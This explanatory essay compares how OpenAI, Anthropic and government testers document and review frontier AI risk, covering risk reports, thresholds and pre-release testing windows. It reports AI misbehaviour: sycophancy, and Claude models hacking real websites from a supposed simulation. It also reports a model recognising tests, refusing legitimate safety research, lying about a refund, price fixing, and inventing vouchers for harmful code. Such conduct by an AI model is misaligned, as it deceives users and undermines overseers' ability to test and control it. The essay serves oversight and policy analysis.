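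OpenAI has also changed its written principles. In October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and support for people's ability to make their own choices. It also dropped much of the detailed advice on style (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*; Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new text warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fairly describes the April update. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. For the same reason, they would make weak test questions. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

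### Whether a quick rollback is enough

One could argue that OpenAI needs a fast way to undo mistakes more than it needs a longer form. The company noticed the problem within three days of starting the rollout and restored the old model about two days later. Each new test takes time to build and can delay harmless updates, and no list of tests will be complete. OpenAI wrote that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

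This argument is strong when faults are easy to see and do little harm before someone fixes them. The April flattery was easy to see, partly because it was so extreme that people shared it as a joke. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months, and its users would probably have given it good ratings. A rollback also doesn't help someone who has already acted on the model's advice.

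A rollback also helps only if the earlier version is better. OpenAI returned its users to an earlier GPT-4o, and even the latest GPT-4o in August 2025 scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's chat model. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. The rollback had reversed the sudden change, but only a sycophancy test could show how much of the sycophancy was there before the update.

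A slower rollout would have been easy to add to either approach. After its small A/B test, OpenAI released the update to everyone in two days. It could have paused at 5% of users for a week while staff read a sample of conversations and followed up on the testers' doubts. Far fewer people would have received the bad advice, and the delay would have mattered little because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle.

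## Anthropic: risk reports and who approves them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model, as OpenAI does. It puts its overall judgement about severe risks in a separate Risk Report, which covers many models and comes out every three to six months. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what these reports contain and who approves them. Until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it assessed severe risks one model at a time.

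### Two reports for one model

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a capability threshold. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

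From October 2024, staff recorded the evidence in two documents. In a capability report, they summarized what they knew about a model's dangerous abilities and had to argue that the model was still far enough from each threshold. If they couldn't, they wrote a safeguards report explaining how the protections met the stricter standard. OpenAI adopted a similar pair of reports in 2025.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the protections as a precaution. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the post announcing version 3 of the policy that it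 had built better classifiers because it needed to comply.

Firm rules also made failures easy to see. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy updates that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 protections, it also narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that many people using a jailbreak posed a greater biological danger than a few employees who might steal a model. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

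### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in early December. It requires these parts in every Risk Report:

| Part | What Anthropic must set out |
|---|---|
| Threats | Which catastrophic risks it assesses, how it chose them and how each could come about |
| Evidence | Test results and other findings on each model's abilities and behaviour |
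| Safeguards | The protections in place and how well they work |
| Risk from each threat | The danger that remains despite the safeguards, and whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold |
| Overall risk | One assessment across all the threats |
| Risk-benefit determination | Whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why |
| Next steps | How it will keep monitoring and reducing the risks |
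| Past decisions | Changes to safeguards since the last report, internal launches between reports, and missed goals |

Most of the first five parts would fit in a system card. The risk-benefit determination goes further because Anthropic has to argue that the remaining risk is worth accepting, while OpenAI's staff only have to show that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The August 2026 report, the second of its kind, is 186 pages long. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers would reject. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows eight numbered claims that support the rating for this threat. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that someone would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread, undetected misalignment. The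 report also includes Claude's own review of the argument.

Numbered claims let critics say exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the claim about covert abilities was probably true for now. He rejected the claim about undetected misalignment, arguing that a company is unlikely to have guarded against a problem it hasn't noticed. He also found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the main threats. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks a few weeks later, so this is a large omission for readers comparing the two companies.

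The section on past decisions may be the most useful part of the template. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months on about 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded its verdict from the February report. Developers have little reason to mention such a lapse in a system card, because it concerns how the company worked, not how the new model performs. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have withheld.

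### How the work is divided with system cards

While a system card describes one model, or a few related ones, at release, a Risk Report describes risk across the whole company as of a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It covers every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, through misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction.

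The August report therefore covered a model that has no system card. Anthropic called it Model 2 and had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. If Anthropic had published documents only at release, the public might never have learned of Model 2.

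The disadvantage is the wait between reports. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5, in June, between the February and August reports. To cover such cases, the policy requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any covered by its published risk analyses. It also requires one within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The analysis can appear in a system card.

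Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is roughly this kind of document. It is dated 7 April, when staff had been using the model for six weeks. The current rule would not necessarily have required it any sooner, because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own determination about the risk, not on the first day of use.

System cards also report how well models follow Anthropic's behaviour specification, which the company calls Claude's constitution. It describes how Claude should behave and why, and Anthropic uses it in training, so it also serves as a design document. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic scored it on 15 dimensions of the constitution, and it beat every earlier model on eight of them. The August Risk Report also counts a model's internal reasoning as misaligned if a well-informed, reasonable person would find it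 inconsistent with the constitution. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no similar test of whether the model followed its principle on flattery.

### Who signs

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

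They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board. Normally neither body has to approve anything. But both must approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar dangers.

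Anthropic must also document more when it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Requiring extra signatures here seems sensible, because a company could use its rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any release. The weak point is the phrase "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the officer may decide whether the rule applies even though it is supposed to check the officer's own decision.

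Two signatures are better than the one that OpenAI's framework requires, though the signers may not be very independent of each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, are both co-founders of Anthropic. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

Approving a Risk Report is also separate from approving a launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases as they come up, and the next report may cover them only after the fact. If Anthropic started using a model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

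Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with few redactions. Until July 2026 everyone with that clearance was entitled to the full text, but Anthropic decided that some details were too sensitive to share that widely in a fast-growing company. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

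### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic may remove material from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or avoid helping someone cause harm. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
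- The redactions leave out so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each make this finding.

The Trust can also request a review of any report. Mowshowitz noted that it gained this power in April 2026 but had not used it for the August report.

A compulsory review must be done by an organisation with no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, conclusions and redactions, and they can publish anything except confidential information. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it. Their criticism can embarrass the company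 or change its next decision, but it probably comes too late to affect the decision in the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

METR, the independent evaluator, has carried out reviews that the policy did not require, on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but because the rules allowed Anthropic to intervene, an outside reader's confidence in the review depends partly on Anthropic's restraint.

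### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic uses "alignment risk" to mean the danger that a model's own misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic mistakenly described this risk as low. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low", the rating in the body of the card.

In August the company raised the rating to "low" in the Risk Report. It cited incidents in cybersecurity exercises in which Claude was supposed to be confined to a simulation but could reach the real internet. According to Mowshowitz, Claude had this unintended access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

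In an analysis of the incidents, Anthropic described a case in which Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Researchers edited the record to make the truth more obvious, and the model still attacked. Anthropic considered this misaligned but limited, because the models only tried to solve the exercise.

The eight claims in the August report still pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating and noticed a simpler reason for it: one of the claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

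Anthropic repeated the change in the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and cited the August report. The two documents should work together this way, since a reader of the card learns the new rating and can look up the argument for it. But anyone who compared the September card with the original June summary would have seen "low" in both and concluded that the rating had not changed.

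The change's practical effect is also unclear. The policy requires no action under either rating, so Anthropic did not have to add a safeguard or delay a model when the rating changed.

### The factor of two

More depends on the threshold for automated AI research, because crossing it can make outside review compulsory. Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if AI dramatically accelerated progress, which requires all of the following:

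- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year:

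- normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold
- progress at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81-fold

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible.

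METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, which it calculated as 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, so "about two" would have been a fairer description than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) mainly criticised disclosure, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Whether it had crossed the threshold mattered for the process because, if Anthropic had concluded in August that a model in the report was over it,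 heavy redactions would have made an outside review compulsory.

METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in the February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. In an updated review, METR (2026) added that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was at least measuring this acceleration.

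The measurement is very uncertain. From August to October, Anthropic gave METR unreleased benchmark scores, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the range is so wide, a company can honestly report that it is above or below a threshold of two.

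Outsiders can't settle the question either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word, and McCandlish, who defended them, admitted that they made METR's work harder to check.

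### Whether crossing the threshold led to outside review

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said in a 10 November filing for its planned share sale that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

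In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, but is uncertain. METR (2026) tested the model before release and also thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the whole company.

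This distinction makes it unclear when outside review is required. In the policy's overview, Anthropic promises externally reviewed Risk Reports once it reaches the threshold, but according to a footnote, the overview only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The detailed rule applies to a report that covers a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic says that the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet.

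That would be a poor reading, because the policy also says the threshold is meant to match the definition of a highly capable model. No compulsory review appears to have followed by early December. The rule would first matter for the next Risk Report, which is due by about mid-February 2027. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. It could remove the doubt by committing to a full review of that report, or the Trust could request one.

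### Reporting in place of conditions

The main objection to version 3 is that Anthropic gave up a promise to hold back dangerous models and replaced it with a promise to write about them. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
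| Replaces the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
| Could sabotage important work if misaligned | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
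| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious security research; records of all critical development work; systematic alignment tests | Make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and the company's own chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows, but gives no guarantee. It won't commit to following the recommendations as a whole unless others do.

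Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

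The company had also hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but they mostly hadn't. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the if-then form by easing the requirements for its higher safety levels, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

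The argument behind all this is that if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

The argument about ambiguous thresholds is the least convincing of these. In May 2025 Anthropic didn't know whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and the old policy still worked because the company treated doubt as a reason to add safeguards. The argument about competition is stronger, but a developer can always say that its rivals would carry on without it, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it did not depend on what rivals did.

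Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a particular case seems harmless, because they will always find reasons to make an exception when a release is near. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks companies do it too easily. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. The second revision, which took effect a week before the date the August report covers, clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed steady. This fits the aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it also made the threshold harder to reach when Anthropic was close to it.

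Version 3 keeps some conditions. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their overall protection or wait. Both conditions depend on knowing a lot about other companies, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have that information.

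For its other plans, Anthropic relies on public goals, which it lists in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on. These goals can produce results, such as an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Missing a goal would cause the company some embarrassment, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard was supposed to stop a launch.

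Anthropic can still pause releases voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. The pause is a stronger measure than anything the August Risk Report led to, but no written condition triggered it, so outsiders have none by which to judge when it should end.

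## Claude Opus 4.6 and testing by outsiders before release

When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers start only after the chief executive has approved the report. Outsiders can have more influence if they test a model before its release, while the developer can still retrain it, add safeguards or delay the launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) records who tested it beforehand and, in most cases, how long they had.

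### The external testing entry

A useful entry on external testing gives the tester, the version of the model, the time allowed, the subject and the result. For Opus 4.6, the card supplies most of this:

| Tester | Version | Time | Subject | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Early snapshot | 3 working days | Whether the model would sabotage AI safety research | No sabotage found |
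| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Not stated | One week | Help for biology experts in a national security context | None given |
| CAISI | Not stated | One week | Hacking, alone and with human experts | New flaws found in real software; no scores |
| Apollo Research | Early checkpoints, received on 24 and 26 January | Not stated | Misalignment | No formal assessment |
| Andon Labs | Not stated | Not stated | Running a simulated vending machine business | Record score, with some lying and price fixing |

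CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Anthropic says in the card that results refer to the released model unless it states otherwise, so CAISI may have had the final version. But AISI and Apollo, a safety research organisation, both started with earlier versions, so it would help to confirm which one CAISI had.

AISI placed Opus 4.6 in simulated work inside an AI company and saw no attempt to sabotage safety research. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%. When AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Because Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence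 of how it behaves elsewhere.

Apollo saw no extreme misalignment in its preliminary tests, but this problem was more obvious there because the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo expected that learning much more would require substantial new experiments that would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic warn readers not to count Apollo's work as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model. AISI and Apollo used different tests, so they could both be right about how often the model mentioned being tested.

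Five days after the release, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In one of the report's main claims, as listed in a review by METR (2026), Anthropic counts external testing among the evidence that showed no sign of dangerous misaligned goals. This is accurate, but Apollo's work can't support the claim, so the external evidence seems to come mainly from AISI's three days of testing.

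Andon Labs found problems with Opus 4.6's conduct while testing how well it could run a business. The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund, didn't send it, and then reasoned about whether it could get away with not paying. It also tried to get competitors to agree on prices. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance would count, and Anthropic was not certain how much this wording mattered. Anthropic advised developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

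None of these testers had a veto. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wrote that the chief executive "decides whatever he wants". That is a little unfair, since Anthropic published Apollo's refusal to endorse the model, but the refusal did not delay the launch.

### What an outside tester needs

The most obvious need is time. Rare behaviour takes many attempts to find, and if a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be about 1%:

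- chance of no sabotage in 300 trials at a rate of 1% = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 trials, and the model would have to behave in tests as it does in real use. Testers also need time to find out what a model can do with better tools. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set-up as with the standard one. An outsider with three days will probably use a set-up close to the standard one and may underestimate the model.

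The tester also needs a version close to the one that users will get. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better in biology and others in hacking, so it used the highest score from any snapshot. A tester with only one early snapshot can't compare scores this way, and later training may add an ability or weaken a safeguard. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed to fit the final model, which reduced this problem.

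Third, outside testers need access with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Anthropic runs many of its own tests of dangerous abilities on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training against harmful answers. Outsiders need similar versions to check its results, and the normal version to test the safeguards.

Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes AISI hacking tests in which the institute turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented people to vouch for harmful code it was trying to get into a public software project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.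 Anthropic then paused some external cyber tests and tightened its controls.

Information about training helps the tester interpret a good result. An earlier AISI audit had found that Claude models refused some legitimate safety research. Anthropic then built its own test for such refusals, and Opus 4.6 showed improvement on that test. If a developer also trains a model on tasks like those in an audit, the model may do better on a repeat audit only because it has learned those tasks. The tester can't distinguish this from a general improvement without knowing what the training included. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models from several stages of development, private configurations and internal security information. Such access is much more useful than a few days with a finished chatbot.

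Finally, testers need to be free to publish. The public learned of the Opus 4.6 results mainly through Anthropic's own card. The card gives AISI's conclusions in AISI's own words and a summary that Apollo endorsed, but only the subject of CAISI's biology tests. The US agency that tests Claude for nuclear risks shares only general measures and guidance even with Anthropic. Testers have good reasons to keep the details of weapons tests secret, but they could still state whether they were satisfied. CAISI may now have less freedom to do so. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order.

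### How long testers have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for this list and a person made spot checks, so its figures are less reliable than those in the original documents. The row for Opus 4.6 below matches Anthropic's card. The rows for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* and from Ticong, and the others from the list.

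| Model and release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release |
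| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | US government | "Weeks"; exact time not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None |

These figures measure slightly different things. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole red-teaming programme, and individual testers may have had much less time. A week of access isn't necessarily a week of work. About a week was common among the models with known times, and OpenAI gave METR much longer with GPT-5. Many developers don't disclose any times, so the table can't show what is normal for the industry.

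The Mythos 5.1 entry relies on a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test the model before release. Only selected US organisations can use Mythos 5.1, but that doesn't seem to explain the decision, since AISI tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. Neither side has said that the relationship is over. AISI may still get the model, but it lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

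### Government access in the United States

Until 2026, the US government tested models mainly through agreements with individual companies. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

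One was a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so ordinary users could wait longer. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

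The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for new models. But on 12 June the government used a different power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

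The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's limits that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow jailbreak and said the demonstration had found only minor, already known software flaws. Outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the test.

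Fortune (2026) reported that the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the next day. Although the government does not license models, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

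OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for about 20 partners. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone* cites a report that officials would approve access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but its description fits the events of June and July fairly well, since both companies waited for official permission before a general release. The paper also treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat that OpenAI must have noticed. That threat can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with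 officials on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman later called the voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### What the government tests and what it keeps secret

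The executive order discloses the subject of the classified tests, which official sets a model's status, and the maximum access period. CAISI's work on Opus 4.6 gives some idea of what such tests might involve. CAISI gave the model hundreds of hacking challenges to solve alone and measured how much it helped human experts with real tasks. The framework was expected to resemble the reviews already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

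The government has not published the ability threshold, the scores of the models it reviewed, or the standard that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had to meet. It finished the framework around 1 August and went through it with invited companies on 4 August. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participants would get the details, and that it was unclear who could be a trusted partner or whether foreign governments would qualify. A company that wasn't invited may have to decide whether to join before it knows the rules.

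*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement.

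Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models on published test questions and attackers might learn new methods from them. But the government could describe its procedure, the kinds of evidence it wants and its grounds for a delay without revealing any questions. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued during the GPT-5.6 preview that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it, and predicted that it would keep refusing general releases until it had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since officials cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, but the public still doesn't know what persuaded them. Without that information, the next developer can't prepare for a test and customers can't tell how much a clearance means.

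### Whether short windows are enough

Developers have a commercial reason to keep testing short. The Next Web pointed out that rivals could court OpenAI's business customers while GPT-5.6 stayed in its small preview. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access should become "the long-term default", and warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. Long testing periods are also harder to fit in when releases come quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a 30-day hold on the finished model would have taken up about 40% of the interval.

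Developers also have safety reasons to limit outside testing before release. Sharing an unreleased model with more organisations increases the risk that it leaks, and a long delay keeps useful tools from people who defend computer networks. Some faults appear only in wide use, so a developer may learn more from a cautious launch with good monitoring than from another week of tests.

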